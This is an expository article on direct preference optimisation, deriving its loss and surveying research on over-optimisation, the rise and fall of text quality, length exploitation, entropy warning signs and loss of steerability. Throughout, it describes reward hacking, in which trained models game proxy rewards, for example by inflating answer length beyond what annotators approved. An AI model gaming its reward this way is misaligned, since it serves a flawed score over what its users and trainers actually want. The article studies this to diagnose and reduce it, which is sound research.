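# Reward hacking and degraded text in direct preference optimisation, and the reference-free alternatives

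## How DPO trains a model on preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person or another model marks one answer in each pair as better, and training shifts the model towards answers of that kind. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind ChatGPT. DPO became popular within months, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant.

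DPO also has a well-known fault, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. Past a certain point, the quantity it optimises keeps improving while the model's text gets worse. Researchers have responded by adding terms to the DPO loss and by proposing alternative losses that drop DPO's frozen reference model. SimPO is the best known alternative. All these methods make small changes to the DPO loss, so this section explains that loss first.

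### Log-probabilities and preference pairs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a prompt $x$ it computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each one conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are unwieldy, so the field works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

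$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$\pi$ is the policy, meaning the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers. The sums of log-probabilities are negative, and their size grows quickly with the length of the answer. For fifty tokens with a typical probability of 0.3 each, the sum is about −60.

Before preference training, developers usually do supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights to raise the log-probability of those answers. They then use preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). In the early datasets, people chose the better answer. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set, for example, has 170,000 dialogues that each end in two candidate replies and a human's choice between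 them. In most of the popular sets, a strong AI model now makes the choice, according to Lambert.

To learn from verdicts one needs a rule that connects them to a score. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the difference:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

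Two answers with equal rewards each have an even chance of being preferred. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO depends on this. The formula is an idealisation. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that human preferences sometimes run in circles (A over B, B over C, C over A) and that annotators disagree, and that a single score per answer can't represent either.

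### The older route

RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a separate reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added layer that outputs one number. Its loss on each pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Then reinforcement learning takes over. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. The objective is

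$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is a penalty on change. Its yardstick is the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, usually from just after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence is the average, over answers that the policy itself generates, of how much more probable they are under the policy than under the reference model:

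$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy moves probability onto answers that the reference model would seldom produce. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, so penalising divergence helps keep the policy where the scores are reliable. Without a penalty, the policy also tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The constant $\beta$ is the amount of extra reward needed to offset one more unit of divergence.

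Reinforcement learning with PPO takes a lot of compute and memory, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains. The policy has to generate new text throughout training, with a reward model and a reference model loaded alongside it. PPO also needs a "critic" network to estimate expected reward.

### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO keeps the objective and gets rid of the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. This is possible because the KL-penalised problem has an exact solution on paper. Write the KL term out as an average, merge it with the reward term and divide by $-\beta$. Maximising the objective is then the same as minimising

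$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

Now take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divide by whatever total makes them sum to one again. The result is a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

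The quantity to minimise can be written in terms of $\pi^*$ as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$. This is the reference model with its probabilities shifted towards high-reward answers, and the shift is larger when $\beta$ is small.

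Nobody can compute this directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are $50{,}000^{100}$ answers of a hundred tokens. Rafailov and colleagues instead turned the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, and the normaliser cancels. What remains is the probability of a human verdict in terms of two language models and nothing else. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, ask for the weights that make the recorded verdicts most probable, and the DPO loss follows:

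$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is how far training has shifted an answer's log-probability from the reference model's value, and the average is over the pairs in the dataset. Each of the two terms inside the sigmoid is an implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and their difference is the margin. The share of pairs with a positive margin is the ranking accuracy, which most training software reports during training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables loses no generality. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, then for any reward function exactly one implicit reward yields the same preferences and the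 same optimal policy.

In practice, DPO is supervised learning on a fixed dataset of preference pairs. The policy generates no text during training. The reference model only supplies log-probabilities for the pairs, and Lambert notes that computing and storing these before training halves peak memory use.

### What each training step does

The gradient of the loss shows how a pair moves the model:

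$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each training step moves against the gradient, which pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor in front of the gradient sets the size of the push. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected answer, one half when the two rewards are equal, and close to 0 when the reward is much higher for the chosen answer.

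This weighting factor guards against degeneration, the breakdown of generated text. In the appendix of the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues describe a cruder method, "unlikelihood" training, which raises the preferred answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected answer's without this weight. On summaries of Reddit posts, the resulting model repeated the word "when" dozens of times in a row. They blamed the unconstrained lowering of the rejected answer's probability, and left the method out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

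For example, suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −55, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the default in the 2023 paper. The reference model is then more likely to produce the rejected answer, which is fairly common and a reason to train the model. The table shows how the values for this pair change during training, with an alternative outcome in the last row.

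| State of the policy | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (same as reference) | −60 | −55 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Early | −59 | −57 | 0.1 and −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| Later | −58 | −61 | 0.2 and −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| Alternative | −64 | −67 | −0.4 and −1.2 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.31 |

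Subtracting the reference values gives the third row, where the chosen answer has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 6. Multiplying by 0.1 gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.6, so the margin is 0.8. The sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.69, and the negative logarithm of 0.69 is 0.371.

In the last row, the chosen answer has become about 55 times less probable than it was at the start. The loss is still the same, because it depends only on the difference between the two shifts.

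With $\beta$ at 0.5, the value that Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the shifts in the third row would give a margin of 4. The loss and the weight would both be 0.018, so the pair would have little further effect on training. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the two log-probabilities would have to move apart by 40 instead of 8 to reach the same margin. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model before the weight becomes small.

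In the second row, the margin is positive, so the pair counts towards ranking accuracy, but the policy is still about seven times more likely to produce the rejected answer than the chosen one. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base a critique of DPO on this gap. At the RLHF optimum, the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities equals the reference model's difference plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. If 60% of annotators would pick the chosen answer in the example, the reward difference is about 0.4, and the log-probability difference at the optimum is −5 + 4 = −1, which still favours the rejected answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only when the reference model is not too far wrong on any pair.

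That claim seems stronger than the algebra supports. The substitution in the derivation is valid whichever answer the reference model favours, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would also leave such a pair misranked. Their practical warning is better supported. DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference model, and its gradient shrinks as the margin grows, so training can stall with a low loss while the policy still favours the worse answer.

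### How researchers measure quality

Neither the loss nor the ranking accuracy measures how good the text is, so researchers have a judge compare the trained model's answers with a baseline's. The model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. The judge is usually a strong language model, because human judges are slow and costly.

The 2023 DPO paper set the pattern for evaluation by using GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Rafailov and colleagues then checked GPT-4's judgements against people's by having both compare DPO summaries directly with PPO summaries. People chose DPO's in 58% of cases. GPT-4 chose them in 47% under a plain prompt and 54% under a prompt that also asked for conciseness. On individual pairs, GPT-4 agreed with people roughly as often as people agreed with each other (67 to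 70% against 65%), which makes an AI judge usable. But changing the prompt moved DPO's result from below 50% to above it, because GPT-4 tended to choose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

Length is the most troublesome bias in this kind of evaluation, because preference training tends to make answers longer. AlpacaEval 2, one of the two benchmarks that recur in work on DPO and its rivals, uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a GPT-4 Turbo baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that the baseline model's own raw win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

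Their correction is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the identity of the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of the win rate at equal lengths. Under the same two instructions, this rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell most places were open ones trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that some of their earlier lead came from verbosity. However, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, a 2024 paper on training models to respect length limits, found that varying the requested length could still move one model's corrected score from 23% to 29%. Differences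 of a few points between training methods therefore deserve some suspicion.

 The six-point swing in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) is as large as many of the gains that new methods report.

The other recurring benchmark is Arena-Hard (in full, Arena-Hard-Auto). In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started from 200,000 questions that users had put to Chatbot Arena, had a language model grade them for qualities such as specificity and difficulty, and kept 500. A judge model compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4, then repeats the comparison with the positions swapped to cancel any bias towards the first answer. The harder questions separate similar models well. On Arena-Hard, 87% of model pairs had confidence intervals that did not overlap, against 23% on the older MT-Bench and 83% on length-controlled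 AlpacaEval. But its basic score has no length correction, so a method that lengthens answers can look better on Arena-Hard than on AlpacaEval 2.

Studies of over-optimisation often need something cheaper and more consistent than either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human with a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then trained the policy against a proxy. Because the gold model defines true quality in this set-up, they could score every checkpoint with it and measure how far the proxy's scores diverged from the gold scores. The gold model is also a learned model with flaws, so the method does not measure how far either model is from what people want.

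### The puzzle

In those experiments, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. In RLHF, this happens because the policy constantly generates new text, some of it unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and the reward model scores some of that text too highly. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce more of the overrated text.

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit and no loop in which the policy generates text and collects a score for it. In the original DPO paper, win rates in dialogue slipped a little late in training, and Rafailov and colleagues asked whether this was a new form of over-optimisation. A year later, a partly overlapping team, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Using GPT-4 win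 rates in place of a gold score, they found that DPO and two related methods degrade much as RLHF does, often before completing a single pass through the data, a result they called puzzling. Recent work treats the result as settled, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites the same rise and fall in quality for methods without a reward model.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that DPO still involves reward modelling, because the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model acts as a reward model. This reward model is a proxy and can be wrong. However, DPO fits it only to answers in a fixed dataset and never uses it to score anything the policy writes. Any damage to the text must therefore come from how training on those fixed pairs changes the probabilities of answers outside the dataset.

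## Quality rises and then falls as training goes on

To measure over-optimisation, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. For each checkpoint, they measure how good its text is and how far it has moved from the reference model, then plot quality against distance. In most of the experiments below, quality rises and then falls as distance grows, so more training does not always help.

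### The pattern in RLHF

Gao and colleagues, who trained policies against small proxy reward models and scored them with a larger gold one, found that a short formula fits the gold score. They measured distance as the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$. Under reinforcement learning the gain in gold score over the starting model follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

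The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy reward model and how much data it was trained on. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, where its derivative is zero. It falls back to zero at a distance $e$ times larger, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. If $a$ is twice $b$, quality peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4, and by 55 the model is no better than when it started.

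The same pattern appears with a more realistic judge than the artificial gold model in these experiments. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-judged preference pairs. They then trained Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, against it with PPO and had GPT-4o compare the checkpoints. The model won 50.8% of comparisons with its starting point after 79 steps and 46.8% after 158 steps, while the reward model's score kept rising. The early gain is too small to mean much, but the later loss is clearer because the final model also lost to the 79-step checkpoint.

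### The same curve under DPO

In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues varied the strength of the constraint by changing $\beta$, since DPO has no separate reward model whose size they could vary. They used models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. After supervised fine-tuning on summaries of Reddit posts, each model was trained for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on 92,000 pairs of better and worse summaries. The three model sizes, seven values of $\beta$ and three losses gave 63 combinations.

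Besides DPO, the team tested identity preference optimisation (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). All three losses are functions of the margin $z$. The table gives each loss in the form the team used, with its value at three margins.

| Method | Loss | At margin 0 | At margin 1 | At margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(z)$ | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | 1 | 0 | 4 |
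| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1-z)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

DPO always rewards a larger margin, but the added reward shrinks as the margin grows. SLiC stops rewarding increases once the margin reaches 1, and IPO pushes the margin back down if it exceeds its target.

For each combination, the team tested the final model and four evenly spaced earlier checkpoints on 256 posts not used in training. GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the human-written one in the dataset, with the two shown in random order. A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about three percentage points, so any single checkpoint is weak evidence, but the same pattern appeared with all three losses. As the constraint weakened and the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. DPO and SLiC showed similar trends on a different model and dataset, Gemma 2 2B trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues.

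The decline can start very early. With a weak constraint, most of the 6.9B runs did best after about 25% of the epoch (roughly 23,000 pairs, or 180 training steps) and then got worse while the KL divergence kept rising. The learning rate warmed up over the first 150 steps, so the best checkpoint came soon after it reached its full value. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because there were only four intermediate checkpoints.

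DPO and SLiC behaved alike, while IPO reached lower KL divergences at the same $\beta$ and over-optimised less. SLiC also stops pushing the margin up once it reaches 1, so that alone does not seem to be enough to reduce over-optimisation. IPO may have done better because it actively pulls the margin back towards its target.

Model size made a larger difference. Under the same settings, the 1B model moved furthest from its reference model, performed worst and began to over-optimise almost at once. The 6.9B model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the computing power to test anything larger, and 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards, so these results do not establish that the problem disappears with scale. Later results from a 35-billion-parameter model, described below, suggest that it does not.

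The team also fitted Gao's formula to their own win-rate curves. It fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a plain quadratic in $d$ had about the same error as Gao's formula. The data therefore support a hump in $d$ without singling out the logarithmic form, so they don't establish that DPO and RLHF share one law of over-optimisation. The constants also come from fitting finished runs, so a developer can't use the formula to predict where a new run will peak.

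### Loss and ranking accuracy do not track quality

A developer may not be able to find the peak from the numbers that training software reports. Rafailov and colleagues compared two of these, the loss and the ranking accuracy, with GPT-4 win rates. For DPO and SLiC, ranking accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models scored higher on both measures. Among IPO models of the same size, higher accuracy did not go with better summaries.

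The loss was no more informative about quality. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a lower loss usually means a better model, so the usual way to choose a checkpoint is by its loss on held-out data. That doesn't work for DPO, where one has to generate text and judge it, which is slower and introduces the judge's biases.

Ranking accuracy and win rate can diverge because they are measured on different answers. Ranking accuracy measures whether the policy has shifted in the right direction on answers that somebody else wrote. Win rate depends on the answers the policy itself writes, which after enough training may look quite unlike either answer in any preference pair.

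### Longer answers

The best-documented flaw that DPO exploits is the bias towards length in preference data. Human annotators tend to prefer longer answers, so chosen answers are often longer than rejected ones, and a model can raise its margin by favouring length in general. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park and colleagues found that DPO models wrote increasingly long answers as training went on, while their true win rate eventually stopped improving.

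Rafailov and colleagues added Park's length penalty to the 2.8B model's loss to remove the incentive for length. The penalty changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, and the penalised model scored higher after a correction for length. But its quality still rose and then fell, which suggests that length is not the whole problem. Over part of the range, the penalised model did worse than the model without the penalty, and the team thought the penalty might make over-optimisation worse.

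They also measured how much of the implicit reward length could explain. For each checkpoint they sampled answers to held-out prompts and fitted a straight line predicting the log-ratio between policy and reference model from the number of tokens:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

$R^2$, the share of the variation in the log-ratio that length accounts for, was much higher for the 1B model than for the two larger ones. At every size, it was also higher when a tight constraint kept the policy from moving far. The team hypothesises that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies on the simplest features that separate chosen from rejected answers, such as length.

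Quality falls most when the constraint is loose, but length explains more of the implicit reward when the constraint is tight. This is evidence against length being the main cause of the decline. The evidence is limited, because $R^2$ can be low even when answers are very long, if other things vary too. Together with the failed length penalty, though, it suggests that models also exploit other features of the data, which are harder to identify and correct for.

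### Two warning signs in the token probabilities

Another possible culprit is the falling probability of the chosen answer, which the DPO loss permits and which is common in practice. Rafailov and colleagues argue that some fall is to be expected. If supervised fine-tuning has already taught the reference model to imitate the chosen answers, they are close to being samples from that model, and so

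$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The left-hand side therefore starts at zero and falls as the policy moves away from the reference model. When the team plotted win rates against the size of this fall, they got another hump, with better summaries at a moderate loss of probability and worse ones at a large loss.

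Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied this relation in larger models. They trained Cohere's Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC, testing six values of each method's main hyperparameter. They measured quality by using a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of competitors such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o.

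The best checkpoints had mid-range values for both the probability of the chosen answer and the gap between the two answers, so a high value on either did not guarantee good results. In some DPO and IPO runs, the gap kept widening after about 1,000 steps while the win probability fell. A curve with a bend fitted the relation between chosen-answer probability and quality better than a straight line did, by about 24% in the 7B model and 26% in the 35B model. The bend was therefore about as strong in the larger model, although the measure of distance here differs from the one in the Pythia experiments.

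Length does not explain this result either. The correlation between the chosen answers' log-probability and the length of the model's own answers was −0.11 in the 7B model and 0.20 in the 35B model, and neither was statistically significant.

Shi and colleagues explain this rise and fall as a trade-off between factual recall and variety. Models that still gave the chosen answers a high probability did better on two recall tests, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Models whose probability for those answers fell produced more varied text, which at first coincided with higher win probabilities on open-ended prompts. Past a certain point, the extra variety consisted of irrelevant or nonsensical words.

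The team then looked for signals that mark this point, and found two in the model's next-token distribution. One is the entropy of the ten most probable tokens, a measure of how evenly they share their probability:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is highest when all ten tokens are equally likely and zero when one token has all the probability. In the DPO and IPO runs it rose at first and later fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in quality. A simplified case with two tokens shows why. Suppose the token from the chosen answer starts with a probability of 0.8 and the other token has 0.2, giving an entropy of 0.72. As training lowers the chosen token's probability to 0.5, entropy rises to its maximum of 1. If that probability then falls to 0.2, entropy returns to 0.72, but the other token is now more likely. Falling entropy at this stage is a sign that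 training has made the chosen answers' tokens less likely than alternatives that nobody marked as good.

The hinge-loss runs went wrong differently. Their entropy kept rising, but the ten most probable tokens held a shrinking share of the total probability. The model therefore chose unlikely tokens more often, which makes text more random and can cause it to switch language partway through. The shrinking share held by the top ten tokens is the second warning sign.

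Both signals take little compute to measure, and Shi and colleagues propose stopping training when they appear. They also tested whether adding an NLL term, which raises the log-probability of the chosen answer, prevents the decline. In DPO runs with three values of $\beta$ and four weights on the term, it had little effect on quality when it barely changed the chosen answers' probability, and when it did raise that probability, it could raise it too far.

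The main weakness of these experiments is their use of a reward model as the judge, since reward models have flaws of their own. The reward model, the 433 prompts and the 7B model are also proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the work exactly. A fixed entropy threshold would also be a mistake for some tasks, such as generating a random number, which calls for a flat distribution.

### Loss of steerability

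Win rates measure how good a model's usual answers are, but more recent work has found damage that they don't always show. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) asked whether a model trained towards one point of view can still adopt the opposite one on request. They call this ability steerability.

Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers each, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. For each dimension, the team used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train one copy of GPT-4.1 mini with DPO towards one end and a separate copy towards the other. Within each run, every preference pair favoured the same side. Each run lasted three epochs of 438 pairs, and the team repeated the twelve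 runs at four values of $\beta$.

A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the individualist answer when told to be individualist and the collectivist answer when told to be collectivist, and likewise for the other dimensions. In a separate recognition test, the model had to identify which answer expressed a given view. On questions held out from training, both scores stayed above 80% with $\beta$ at 2, a tight constraint, but fell below 25% with $\beta$ at 0.05. (The paper reports the inverse of these values, 0.5 and 20.) A $\beta$ of 0.05 is half the default in the original DPO paper, so it is not an unusual setting.

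The model's default answers had moved almost completely to the trained side at every value of $\beta$. Loosening the constraint therefore barely increased the trained behaviour, but it made the model lose an ability that the data never covered. A developer who looked only at default answers could not have told the mildest run from the most damaging one.

The result is limited evidence about over-optimisation because the training data were one-sided by design, unlike ordinary preference data, and the team ran each configuration only once. The fault also isn't specific to DPO, since supervised fine-tuning on the same questions cut a Llama 3.1 model's steerability from 88% to 0.9%. When that model wrote free-form answers instead of choosing between two options, it could still produce arguments for the opposite view to some extent, so multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the loss. A short round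 of training on the recognition task brought Llama's steerability back to 95%, which suggests that the earlier training had made the ability hard to reach but hadn't destroyed it.

### Overfitting or reward hacking

Researchers disagree about what to call the decline under DPO. Dai and colleagues argue that it is overfitting, in which the policy learns the labels of a fixed dataset too closely and generalises worse to new prompts. They reserve "reward over-optimisation" for reinforcement learning, where a reward model scores the policy's unfamiliar answers too highly.

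Their experiments show this second process. They sorted the answers that a policy wrote during PPO training by whether every token was plausible under a model of the reward model's training data. When all the tokens were plausible, the proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 76% of comparisons. When some were not, agreement fell to 58%, not far above chance. Answers with implausible tokens also became more common as training continued. DPO has no such loop in which the policy writes new answers and a reward model scores them.

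Dai and colleagues also report that a DPO model beat the original Alpaca-7B in 66% of comparisons and a PPO model in 62%, and conclude that DPO avoids reward over-optimisation. The comparison doesn't establish this, because a model can still be much better than its starting point after its quality has peaked and begun to fall.

Rafailov and colleagues use the term "reward hacking", but acknowledge that it is not well defined for DPO and that the causes may differ from those in RLHF. They argue that a formula ties the policy to the implicit reward, so any error in that reward on unfamiliar answers is also an error in the probability the policy assigns them. They also prove that the loss leaves these probabilities largely undetermined.

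Two of their measurements fit poorly with ordinary overfitting. Quality often starts to decline within the first epoch, before the model has seen any pair twice, so it has had little chance to memorise individual examples. Ranking accuracy on held-out prompts also has almost no relation to the win rate. If the model were simply failing to generalise from its training pairs, accuracy on new pairs should fall along with quality.

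"Overfitting" is still accurate in one respect, because DPO doesn't search for flaws in a scoring system the way reinforcement learning does. "Reward hacking" best fits length exploitation, in which the model takes a real bias in the data and extends it beyond what any annotator approved. For the rest of the decline, "over-optimisation" is the safer term, since it describes the rise and fall in quality without implying a cause.

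The standard remedies for overfitting are more data and earlier stopping. But if the problem lies in answers that no preference pair covers, more pairs of the same kind may help little, and the loss needs some way to control the probability of text outside the dataset. Dai and colleagues themselves list a bias towards such text among DPO's known faults, so the two explanations are closer than their different terms suggest.

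## Why the built-in penalty does not hold the model back

DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but its loss does not include that penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ remains only as a multiplier on the log-ratios of answers in the dataset. Raheja and Pochhi say that the constraint therefore holds only at the optimal solution, not during training. But the constraint can fail even at an optimum, because the loss can have many optimal solutions, some very far from the reference model.

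The built-in penalty does not hold the model back because the preference pairs cover a tiny fraction of the possible answers and because most pairs have no conflicting labels in the dataset.

### Answers outside the data do not affect the loss

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) explain the coverage problem by treating DPO as a form of logistic regression. For a given prompt, $\Delta$ is a very long vector with one entry for every possible answer $y$. Each entry $\Delta(y)$ is the amount by which training has shifted that answer's log-probability.

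A preference pair then becomes a row $q_i$ with +1 in the chosen answer's position, −1 in the rejected answer's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the row by the vector gives $\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^{\top} \Delta\big)$$

where $g$ is $-\log\sigma$ for DPO. Stack the rows into a matrix $Q$. It has one row per pair and one column per possible answer, so the columns vastly outnumber the rows. Many changes $u$ to the vector therefore satisfy $Qu = 0$ and leave the loss exactly as it was. These changes make up the null space of $Q$.

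A policy that minimises the loss can be changed into a bad one with the same loss. Lowering the log-probability of every rated answer by the same amount leaves the differences between them, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The freed probability can then go to an answer that appears in no pair. The shift can be any size, so there are infinitely many such policies.

The formal version requires a direction in the null space that involves only rated answers, and Rafailov and colleagues suggest that conflicting preferences can provide one. An equal shift of all the rated answers is always such a direction, so the argument applies more broadly than their wording implies. Conflicting preferences matter instead because they give the loss a minimum at finite values.

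Their example has three possible answers. One annotator preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$, another preferred $y_2$ to $y_1$, and nobody rated $y_3$. The table uses a reference model that gives each answer a third of the probability.

| Policy | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | Shift of $y_1$ and $y_2$ | Margin | Loss per pair | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
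| Only rated answers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.41 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.41 |
| Almost only the unrated answer | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.99 | −4.20 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.04 |

All three policies minimise the DPO loss for any value of $\beta$, even though the last one answers almost every prompt with text that nobody has judged. Under the original objective, by contrast, the KL penalty would make the reference model the only optimum if a reward model scored the three answers equally.

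This proves that bad minima exist, but not that training reaches them. If training started from the reference model, the gradients of the two conflicting pairs would cancel and the policy would not change.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that a small error in the implicit reward is enough to open the same gap. Suppose the ideal policy uses only rated answers, and the trained policy's implicit reward is 0.1 too low for every one of them. Each rated answer's probability is then $e^{-0.1/\beta}$ times what it should be. With $\beta$ at 0.1 that factor is 0.37, and the remaining 63% of the probability has to go to answers outside the data. In the paper's proof, the reference model gives those answers zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite.

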